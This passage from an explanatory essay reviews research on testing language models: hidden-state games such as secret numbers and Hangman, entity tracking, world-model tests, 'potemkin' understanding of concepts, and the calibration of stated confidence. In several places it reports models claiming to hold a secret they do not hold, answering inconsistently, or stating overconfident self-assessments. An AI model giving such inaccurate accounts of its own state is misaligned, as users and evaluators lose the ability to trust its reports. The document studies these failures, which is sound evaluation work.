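Dividing each count by 200 gives an estimate of that yes-probability, such as 0.605 for the number 7. The ten estimates sum to 217/200, or 1.085. The sum has a standard error of about 0.06, so it is compatible with a true sum of 1.

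Most of the other models had sums far from 1. Seven had a sum of exactly 0, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, so they said no to every value in all 2,000 runs. Four more were within 0.05 of 0. One of these, o1-Mini, has a published sum of −0.005, which is impossible for probabilities and is presumably a misprint. A model that says it has a number and then denies all ten possibilities isn't honestly reporting a settled choice. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models say no because any single guess out of ten is probably wrong.

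A sum of 1 is necessary for a settled choice but doesn't prove one. A model that picks nothing and answers yes to 10% of all guesses would also get a sum of 1. GPT-4o seems to have done something like this, with a strong preference for 7. With other ranges, its sum was 0 for two numbers, 2.18 for three, 1.6 for five, 0.92 for seven, 2.03 for nine and 0.08 for twenty. The sum for three numbers means it answered yes to about 73% of guesses. Its good result with ten numbers therefore looks like a coincidence, and a tester should try several ranges before treating a sum near 1 as evidence of a settled choice.

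### The yes/no object game

Huang and colleagues also asked two models to think of an object and answer up to 250 random comparison questions, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. They counted a contradiction once no object could fit all the answers, for instance when a model had said its object was heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of its games.

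In a control, Huang and colleagues named the object to GPT-4o at every step. The results suggest that the missing object is not the main bottleneck, although the researchers call it that.

| What GPT-4o received | Games without a contradiction | Average questions before a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 13.5% | 74.6 |
| The correct rankings by weight, length and so on | 3.0% | 55.3 |
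| The name of its object at every step | 21.0% | 68.3 |
| Both | 27.5% | 87.8 |

Naming an object at every step raised the share of games without a contradiction by only 7.5 percentage points, which is barely more than chance could produce with 200 games. If GPT-4o had contradicted itself mainly because it had not settled on an object, this should have prevented most of the contradictions. Even with both kinds of help, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Many of the contradictions must therefore have other causes, such as ordinary mistakes in comparing two objects. Even a model that makes a mistake on only one question in 200 will answer 250 questions without a mistake just 29% of the time.

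The same researchers based a third task on a conjuring trick. The tester tells the model to think of four numbers, then to repeat, move and discard them. Whatever the four numbers were, the last one left must equal one that the model set aside earlier, so the tester can check the result without knowing the numbers. Nine of the 11 models that attempted this without written reasoning succeeded in 8 or fewer of 150 trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, succeeded in all 150.

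That doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 had kept four numbers in mind. It could have made up four numbers and worked through all the steps only when the final question arrived. A model can also pass without following the steps, by answering both questions with the same number.

### Hangman in several copies

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) have a model host a game of Hangman. The model is supposed to choose a secret word, and a program guesses letters. After four turns, the researchers copy the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they ask the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they ask a yes-or-no question about whether the secret is a particular word. They ask about five words, including the revealed one, that all fit the letters shown so far.

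If the board shows "_ a _ e _", for example, the words might include "paper", "water" and "baker". A host that had chosen "paper" would say yes to that word and no to the other two. A game counts as a failure if the model has already revealed its word. Otherwise, the game has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Answer about the revealed word | Answers about the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent | Yes | No to all |
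| Over-confirmation | Yes | Yes to at least one |
| State substitution | No | Yes to at least one |
| All denial | No | No to all |

A model that answered all five questions by tossing a coin would be self-consistent in 1 game out of 32, or about 3%. A guesser does best by answering yes 20% of the time, which makes it self-consistent in about 8% of games.

Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models in this way, with 50 games for each combination of model and method. They also ran a version in which the model has a secret medical condition and answers questions about symptoms, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis. In the table, "reasoning kept" means the model could see all its hidden reasoning from earlier turns. "Private notes" means a fixed procedure updated a short hidden note after every turn.

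| Model | Hangman: no private memory | Hangman: reasoning kept | Hangman: private notes | Diagnosis: no private memory | Diagnosis: reasoning kept | Diagnosis: private notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% | 14% | 82% | 56% |

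Without private memory, all the Hangman scores are low enough that lucky guessing could explain them. The researchers also tried four existing memory systems, which save and search the visible conversation. None scored above 14% at Hangman, as expected, since the secret word isn't in the conversation.

Private memory doesn't guarantee success. Qwen3 32B didn't score above 20% in the diagnosis game with any method, and without private memory it often revealed the condition.

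The 26% for GPT-OSS 120B is too high for simple guessing, but it may have come from a favourite answer. When asked to reveal the condition, this model strongly favoured sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. A model that says yes to its favourite and no to everything else can be self-consistent without remembering anything. In Hangman, the same model's favourite word was "planet". If copies of a conversation reveal the same secret when asked, their agreement is therefore weak evidence of a settled choice, because they may all be naming a favourite. Asking about other words makes the test harder to pass, and in Hangman GPT-OSS 120B usually failed because it often said yes to several words.

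### What the proof rules out

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model can't play such games properly if its only input is the visible conversation. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "paper" and "water", and the player guesses P. A host with "paper" must fill in two letters, while a host with "water" must say that there is no P. The model gets the same text in both cases, so it has to give the same reply, or choose at random with the same odds, and it will go wrong for at least one of the two words. Its internal activations don't help, because it computes them from the same text. It could write the word into the conversation, but then the player would see it.

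The argument assumes that the secret could be either word, given the text. A host that always plays "planet", or that derives its word from the player's opening message by a fixed rule, needs no memory and will never contradict itself. So the proof shows that a model without private memory can't stick to a freshly chosen word, which is what people expect of a Hangman host. It doesn't show that every such model must fail the test with the copies. The evidence for that failure comes from the experiments.

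The proof applies only where the interface discards the model's private reasoning after each reply, as many interfaces did in 2025. Baldelli and colleagues tested three chat products that November, and Gemini 3 showed the problem most clearly. It told the user that it had a word in mind, which was true at the time, since the summary of its reasoning gave the word as "GALAXY". That statement was out of date by the next message. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the new summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered no.

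Some interfaces now keep the model's earlier reasoning. By default, OpenAI leaves it out for models released before GPT-5.6 and includes it for the GPT-5.6 family. Developers can choose either setting on supported models, and each response shows which one applied. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning by default on Claude Fable 5, on its Opus models from version 4.5 onwards, and on its Sonnet models from version 4.6 onwards. This default does not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model and one of the three products that failed at Hangman.

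Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the developer's program receives the reasoning in encrypted form and has to send it back with each new message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that the company's own applications do this for the user.

The proof therefore doesn't cover a model that can still read its earlier reasoning, and the "reasoning kept" results suggest that such a model can usually host Hangman. It still has to put a word into its reasoning, however. Claude models can skip reasoning on simple requests, and GPT-5.1 showed none when it hosted the game. The reasoning can also get lost later, for example when a developer switches to a model from a different OpenAI family mid-conversation. Anyone who reports a result on this test should name the model, the interface and its settings, because the same model may pass with one setting and fail with another.

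### States described in the text

Memory is less of an obstacle when the text describes the state and every change to it. The model then has to work out what follows from the text. Researchers call this entity tracking.

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested language models with short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key into a basket, moves it to a box, and then moves a photo from the basket to a bag. The question is where the key is now. They also gave the stories to 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each one and 15 seconds to respond. People were right 75.3% of the time when they had to name the place and 79.3% of the time in a forced choice, and they did worse when there were more objects and moves. Two large models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B,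 were almost always right at every level of difficulty.

Much smaller models also did well. Drożdż and Heilbron tested these by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation of the story. By this measure, the open Pythia models reached human accuracy at 410 million parameters. Replacing the objects with made-up words, or with unlikely things such as a volcano or happiness, changed the scores by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't relying on knowledge of where people usually keep things.

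The small models' task may still have been easier than the word "tracking" suggests. In these stories, the last sentence or two to mention an object also say where it went, so a model can answer from those sentences alone. Some of the incorrect continuations name a place that hasn't appeared in the story, and a model can reject those just by favoring places already mentioned. The two continuations also differ in where the object goes next, so they aren't a true matched pair.

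Saying what a particular box contains is harder, because the model has to collect everything put into the box and leave out everything later taken out. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* with texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain at first, describes changes such as taking a jar out of one box or moving an apple to another, and ends with "Box 1 contains the" for the model to complete.

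A model could do this by updating a list of all seven boxes as it reads, or it could wait until the last sentence names a box and then gather what the text says about that one. To find out which, Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of CodeLlama-13B at the last word before its answer. One set of probes was trained to identify which box each object was in. Their accuracy on the objects in the text stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. A second set was trained to identify only whether each object was in the box named in the question, and their accuracy reached nearly 90%, where chance is about 50%. The first set covered at most a fifth of the distance from chance to a perfect score, and the second covered about four fifths.

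So the model seems to look up the box it is asked about instead of keeping the whole list up to date. The probes also found no sign that it worked through the changes in order, either while reading or from one layer of the network to the next. (A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, since the model may store it in a form that such a probe can't read.)

Looking things up is a reasonable method, and a person with the text on the desk would probably do the same. But Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama handles removals badly, because it marks an object as removed without tying the mark to a particular box. The benchmark they started from couldn't reveal this because each object was in only one box, so removing it from that box removed it altogether. They therefore wrote new texts, 300 for each of three situations, in which this shortcut gives the wrong answer.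 The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. The text removes "the hat" from Box 0, which has no hat. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. The text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

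The hat text is a little unfair, because a reader might think "Box 0" is a mistake and remove the hat from Box 3. The pill text isn't ambiguous in this way, and both models often failed it.

Tang and colleagues then erased the removal mark from CodeLlama's activations in the cases where the model had failed. This restored the missing object in 66% of the hat cases and 73% of the pill cases, which is good evidence that the mark caused those errors. It restored the object in only 24% of the peach cases, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

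### Two routes to one place

The peach text is an example of a more general test. Suppose the peach is put straight into Box 0 in one text and moved there from Box 1 in another. Both texts describe the same final state, so a model that tracks the state should answer every later question the same way after either one. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into two tests for anything with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

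In a town with a grid of streets, a driver who goes one block east and then one block north reaches the same corner as a driver who goes north first and then east. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same onward routes after both journeys.

The distinction test uses journeys that end at different corners. Suppose both corners are on the same street, which ends two blocks east of the first corner and one block east of the second. Going east once is legal from either corner, so asking only about the next turn can't distinguish them. Going east twice is legal only from the first corner, so a model that can tell them apart should allow "east, east" after a journey to the first corner and reject it after a journey to the second. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, guarantees that such a sequence exists for any two states that really differ.

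Vafa and colleagues use a variant of the game Connect 4 to show how little a test of single moves can reveal. The board has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and play continues until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

For a realistic case, the researchers trained models on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan. Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from shortest routes with simulated variation in traffic, and some from random wandering. They also forced detours by replacing some of a model's chosen turns with random legal ones.

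| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random | about 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

By the usual standard, all three models had learned the streets, and one of the two trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could also read the driver's current position from each model's activations in more than 90% of cases. But the two models trained on shortest routes did much worse on the new tests.

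Those low scores should be interpreted with care. In the compression test, a pair of journeys fails if the model allows even one continuation after one journey but not after the other. The researchers count a turn as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%, so a pair can fail because a turn is just above 1% after one journey and just below it after the other. Training on shortest routes also does little to make a model give any probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. This lowers the model's distinction score even if it has learned that the street is there.

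The detours avoid both problems because they test whether the model can still reach the destination. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. The model trained on random routes did almost as well as before until they replaced more than half of its turns, even though it had failed half of the compression test. In this experiment, the distinction score predicted better than the compression score whether a model could handle detours.

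Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on computer-generated games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games did badly on the tests and failed as soon as moves were forced. In both cases, the weaker model had seen a narrow selection of what the rules allow, because good players avoid most legal moves and the shortest routes avoid most legal turns.

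They also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models on this test, Qwen 1.5 110B, did so 53% of the time. The paper's text says that no model exceeded 40%, which is inconsistent with its own results. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

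In later work, which Drożdż and Heilbron cite, Vafa and others studied planets instead of streets. Models trained on the paths of planets failed to recover the Newtonian mechanics behind them.

The full tests need an exact list of what the rules allow, which exists for a board game but not for most conversations. A tester can still use the same method on, for example, a model that manages a stockroom. One text could say that shelf A holds 40 boxes and shelf B holds 10, and another that 50 boxes arrived at shelf A and 10 of them were moved to shelf B. The model should give the same answers about the current stock after either text. A third text, in which only 9 boxes are moved, would test whether the model's answers change when they should.

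## Checking whether a model understands a concept it can define

GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It was then asked to fill in the last word of the third line of a short poem whose first line ended in "out", and it chose "soft". When asked afterwards, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

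*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, which were only façades. A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it correctly answers questions that would show understanding in a person, but doesn't understand the concept.

### Why exams work on people

An exam can test only a few of the ways a student might use a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this is enough because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

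They formalize an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that assigns 1 to each relevant string, such as a possible definition or example, if the string is valid under that interpretation, and 0 if it is not. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people hold. A keystone set is a smallest set of strings such that any interpretation in F that agrees with *f*\* on all of them must be *f*\*.

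For the ABAB scheme, the keystone set might contain only the definition. A person who misunderstands the scheme, perhaps by thinking that neighbouring lines rhyme, will also define it wrongly. A correct definition therefore rules out every mistake that people make about the scheme. It doesn't rule out mistakes that only a model would make, so an exam that is valid for people can be invalid for models.

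Under the formal definition, a single wrong answer makes *f* differ from *f*\*, so a poet who miscounts a syllable once would not count as understanding haikus. The argument therefore depends on evidence that models make mistakes more often than people who can give the same definition, or make different kinds of mistakes.

### What the experiment found

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each of these 32 concepts, and judged 211 of the 224 definitions (94.2%) correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks: classifying examples as fitting the concept or not, generating examples that met certain constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit.

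After a correct definition, the failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The first figure isn't a share of wrong answers. Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 mean chance, and 0.55 stands for about 27.5% wrong. They didn't double the other two figures. (The conference version of the paper prints 0.44 for classifying in one table, but its own figures for the seven models average 0.55.)

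The domains differ greatly, which the overall rates don't show. The table below averages the seven models' published rates and converts the classification rates back to plain error rates.

| Domain | Classifying: wrong | Generating: wrong | Editing: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The 71% probably includes many arithmetic errors. One kind of prompt asked for a game in which a player chooses the first action with an exact probability at equilibrium, and some prompts also required every payoff to be different. A model could understand equilibrium and still get the numbers wrong. Game theory also accounted for 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that domain.

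With the psychological biases, the models were worst at classifying examples and best at generating them. Psychologists accepted most of the generated examples, which would be surprising if the models had misunderstood the biases. The problem is more likely the classification material, 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In one, a 19-year-old man finds it suspicious that his girlfriend hides her phone. Psychologists had to decide whether he shows naive cynicism, which means assuming that other people have selfish motives or hidden agendas while considering oneself unbiased. Reasonable people could answer either way. Three psychologists labelled each case and the majority decided, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed, so some of the 35% could be ordinary disagreement about hard cases.

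Mancoridis and colleagues consider the objection that a definition alone is too small a keystone. They added correctly classified examples to it and measured how often a model then answered all ten further questions about the concept correctly. With four examples added, they report that this rate rose from 0.19 to 0.40, an increase they call modest. But this is a strict standard, since a model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 39% of the time.

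### Whether a model agrees with itself

A model could fail these tasks because it has a consistent but wrong idea of the concept, or because its answers are inconsistent with each other. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own text in a separate query and asked whether the text was an example of the concept.

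The models contradicted themselves on 11% of the texts on average (0.22 on the doubled scale). GPT-4o did so on 32% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 31%, but DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which both reason in writing before they answer, did so on only 2% and 1.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate for game theory was 52%, slightly worse than guessing. A bias towards yes could explain that result as well as an incoherent concept could, since half of the texts were meant to be non-examples and a model that said yes to everything would have a rate of 50%.

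Another procedure needs no human labels. A model answers a question from MMLU, the exam benchmark. If the answer is right, the model writes five related questions and answers them. It also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer, then grades both versions in separate queries. The grades differed from the expected grades in 31% of cases, or 0.62 on the doubled scale. In one example, a model was asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

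Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound, because the procedure misses cases where a model wrongly accepts a bad answer. It is better described as a lower bound on errors than on misunderstandings, because it also includes slips in counting generations and failed attempts to make a right answer wrong. o3-mini hardly ever contradicted itself about its examples but scored 0.66 here, so the two procedures don't seem to measure the same thing.

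### The missing human comparison

The potemkin study never gave its tasks to people who could define the concepts. Instead, it compares models with people through a set of model mistakes that the researchers selected because people typically wouldn't make them. Some are convincing, such as rhyming "out" with "soft", but hand-picked cases can't show how common such mistakes are. The 32 concepts also include accismus (a feigned refusal of something one wants) and synesis (grammatical agreement by meaning instead of form), and plenty of people could memorise those definitions for an exam and then fail to apply them to an unfamiliar sentence.

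A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes this objection and also criticises the Reddit material and the doubled scores. (It wrongly halves the generating and editing rates too when it undoes the doubling.) Its writer still thinks that people would fail less often than 20–30% of the time, and takes the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. That seems a fair reading. The study shows that a correct definition was weak evidence that these models would use a concept correctly, but not how much weaker than it would be for a person.

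The seven models are also old, dating from 2024 or early 2025, and as of December 2026 no one appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on newer ones. Evaluations often lag behind the newest models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined 12,668 papers that evaluate language models and found that the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

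### Explaining a procedure and carrying it out

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, makes a stronger claim about procedures. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and gave the difference as 0.21. When Zhang asked how to compare decimals, the model described the method correctly and used the same two numbers as an example, this time with the right result.

Zhang argues that the way language models are built makes such failures unavoidable. A model's representation of "9.11" mixes every context in which that text occurs, including software versions, so it isn't firmly tied to arithmetic. The layers that produce new values can only approximate exact operations. And training a model to predict the next word gives it no mechanism for using a description of a procedure to control its calculation. Zhang expects these failures to persist across model families and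 sizes unless the architecture changes.

The decimal example is good evidence that the model could explain a procedure it failed to carry out. It's much weaker evidence of why, since a model could also have learned decimals badly and need only more training. Zhang limits the analysis to models without tools or written reasoning, and cites a proof that writing out intermediate steps greatly extends what a transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, can compute. He calls written steps a way round the limits rather than a cure. But a person who needs paper for long division can still do long division, and the same standard seems right for a model. Comparing two short decimals also takes very little computation, so it's doubtful that these limits explain even the opening example.

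Later results count against the prediction. Current models solve open mathematical problems with proofs that software checks line by line. These proofs apply definitions throughout, and misapplying even one would make the check fail. In coding, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports a score of 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and 97% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the seven models in the potemkin study.

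These successes show that language models can do more than recite definitions. They are weaker evidence of how reliably a model applies a concept on its first attempt, because a model can try again when a proof checker rejects its proof or its program fails. It gets no comparable feedback when it wrongly identifies a Reddit post as an example of naive cynicism.

### Results on newer models

The closest test on models of 2026 uses the definitions themselves. For *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping some words. They asked models whether each definition was correct. The sensitivity and criterion in the last two columns below come from their published rates. "Yes" means accepting a definition,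 so a positive criterion means the model leans towards rejecting definitions.

| Model | True definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 63.0% | 0.99 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 0.79 | 1.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 0.65 | 1.09 |

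Ejaz and colleagues attribute the high rejection rates to a bias towards rejection "rather than genuine discriminative understanding". These models clearly had that bias, but all of them could also tell true definitions from false ones to some degree. GPT-5.2 with reasoning did this better than Opus 4.6, although it accepted only a third of the true definitions.

Some of the errors came from knowing the concept. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a primary element fails, and the false version left out the primary element. GPT-5.2 added the missing part when it paraphrased the definition, then accepted the incomplete text. Ejaz and colleagues say that people would also find a similar deletion hard to notice.

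Newer models also sometimes replace an unfamiliar rule with a familiar one. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro invented laws of physics. Models that failed typically named the invented rule correctly but calculated with a standard one. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* changed one condition in a problem so that the usual method no longer applied. The resulting errors can have a predictable structure. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations gave exactly the wrong number that the researchers had predicted from the usual method.

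Sometimes a model has the relevant knowledge but needs a prompt to use it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested small open models on what a character in a story believed and what the character would do next. Llama 3.1 8B got 99.4% of the belief questions right but only 28.9% of the action questions. Guessing between the two options would have scored about 50%, so the model was following some wrong rule. Reminding it of the character's state of mind raised its score on the action questions to 63.2%.

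More reasoning can have a similar effect on larger models. In *PetriBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about systems that change from state to state, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the medium items rose from 57.5% at its medium reasoning setting to 82.5% at its highest. At the highest setting it got only 69.0% of the hard items right, and many weaker models scored about 50%. So a model that follows rules well over a few steps may still fail when a problem takes many steps.

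### A worked test for one concept

Strict dominance, one of the game theory concepts in the potemkin study, suits a short test because software can check every answer. When two players choose at the same time, a strategy is strictly dominant if it gives its player a higher payoff than every alternative, whatever the other player does.

The tester first asks the model, in a new conversation, to define a strictly dominant strategy. The answer is correct if it defines this as a strategy with a strictly higher payoff than every alternative, whatever the opponent chooses.

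Next, the model sees ten matched pairs of games and must say whether the player has a strictly dominant strategy in each game. The two games in a pair differ by one number, which reverses the answer. In the table, "5, 4 / 3, 1" means that playing Top gives the player a payoff of 5 if the opponent plays Left and 4 if the opponent plays Right, while playing Bottom gives 3 and 1.

| Pair | What it checks | Answer is yes | Answer is no |
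|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top dominates | 5, 4 / 3, 1 | 5, 0 / 3, 1 |
| 2 | Bottom dominates | 2, 1 / 6, 3 | 2, 1 / 1, 3 |
| 3 | A tie spoils Top | 5, 4 / 3, 2 | 5, 2 / 3, 2 |
| 4 | A tie spoils Bottom | 1, 3 / 4, 6 | 1, 3 / 4, 3 |
| 5 | Top has a much larger total | 9, 1 / 2, 0 | 9, 1 / 2, 2 |
| 6 | Top's worst payoff is below Bottom's best | 8, 2 / 7, 1 | 8, 2 / 7, 3 |
| 7 | Negative payoffs | −1, −4 / −2, −6 | −3, −4 / −2, −6 |
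| 8 | Large payoffs | 1200, 850 / 1100, 840 | 1200, 850 / 1100, 860 |
| 9 | A story about shop prices, with no table | 50, 80 / 40, 70 | 50, 80 / 40, 90 |
| 10 | Top always pays the same | 6, 6 / 5, 5 | 6, 6 / 5, 7 |

The tester asks each of the 20 questions in its own conversation and notes whether the model could reason or run code. It is best to avoid payoffs such as 9.9 and 9.11, because an error there might come from trouble comparing decimals. A model that guesses separately on every question gets six or more of the ten pairs right only about 2% of the time. Even a model that gets all ten right could have a true success rate of about 72%, so this test can reveal a serious failure but can't establish near-perfect reliability.

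The tester then asks the model to invent a game with two choices for each player, in which the first player has a strictly dominant strategy and the second doesn't. Both requirements are about strict dominance itself, unlike an instruction to avoid adverbs or repeated numbers. Software checks whether the game meets them.

Finally, the tester shows the game to the model in a new conversation, without saying who wrote it, and asks about each player in turn. The intended answers are yes and no, so the tester can detect a model that always says yes. If the game is wrong and the model now notices, it can judge the concept better than it can produce an example, as with "out" and "soft". *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a gap in the same direction in newer models with reasoning turned off. The models judged 93–96% of items correctly, but when they had to list the acceptable items themselves,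 GPT-5.1 scored 26 points lower and a Claude Opus model 8 points lower. If the game is wrong and the model accepts it, a consistent misunderstanding is more likely. It's worth repeating these last two steps ten times, since one game is only one trial.

The pattern of errors matters as much as their number. A model that fails only pairs 3 and 4 has probably confused strict dominance with weak dominance, which allows ties. Students make that mistake too, and a better explanation might correct it. If a model defines strict dominance perfectly but fails different pairs each time it takes the test, its errors would look more like what Mancoridis and colleagues describe. To find out whether only models make such errors, the tester should give the same ten pairs to people who can define strict dominance.

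## Checking whether stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A tester can ask a model several hundred questions and record, for each answer, the model's stated confidence and whether the answer was right. From these records, the tester can measure the model's calibration (whether it is right about 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure) and its discrimination (whether its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones). A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

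The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |share right in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

*N* is the total number of answers and *n*ᵦ is the number in bin *b*. The tester can measure discrimination with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count as half).

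Suppose two models each get 70% of their answers right. The first gives 70% confidence for every answer. The second gives 90% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, so its confidence is 10 points too low on 70% of its answers and 60 points too high on the other 30%. The second model's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.25.

| | Always says 70% | Says 90% when right, 60% when wrong |
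|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.115 |

The model whose confidence is always 70% has a perfect ECE, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also warns about constant confidence. A user of the other model could throw out every answer marked 60%. That model's calibration is also easy to fix by reading 90% as 100% and 60% as 0%, whereas no such relabelling can make the constant model's confidence informative.

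The last row of the table shows the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so the more useful model scores better here, but you can't tell from a poor score alone which of the two is weak.

### The two measures in practice

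A model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated and still help separate the problems it can solve from those it can't. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 conjectures in geometric analysis. On average, the model put its chance of resolving a conjecture at 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the gap between those percentages, so nearly all the calibration error came from overconfidence. But the AUROC was 0.714, which means the model tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it went on to resolve. Someone with time to look at only ten conjectures would do better to start with those the model rated most likely than to pick at random.

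With only nine successes, that AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Forecasting 10.3% every time would have scored 0.09, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a conjecture because every conjecture would get the same forecast.

Confidence signals can also have similar calibration but differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with a signal based on consensus among answers and with one taken from inside the model. All three had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04, with no detectable difference between them. But the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, where resolution is the part of the Brier score that rewards separating right answers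 from wrong ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because the figures for the three signals come from different sets of questions.

A model's accuracy doesn't show how well its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model didn't have the best Brier score, and newer models weren't always better than older ones.

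### Allowing for how well the model does the task

A model that is better at a task will usually have a higher AUROC for its confidence, even if it is no better at judging itself. Suppose a model has to say whether someone has deleted a "the" from a sentence. The further its evidence falls from its threshold, the more likely it is to be right and the more confident it should be. When d' is low, nearly all the evidence falls close to the threshold, so even a model that uses its evidence perfectly can't separate its mistakes from its right answers very well.

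The size of this effect follows from the equal-width normal curves used earlier to define d'. For a model that favours neither answer, confidence based on this evidence can reach an AUROC of at most 0.66 if d' is 1, 0.80 if d' is 2, and 0.90 if d' is 3.

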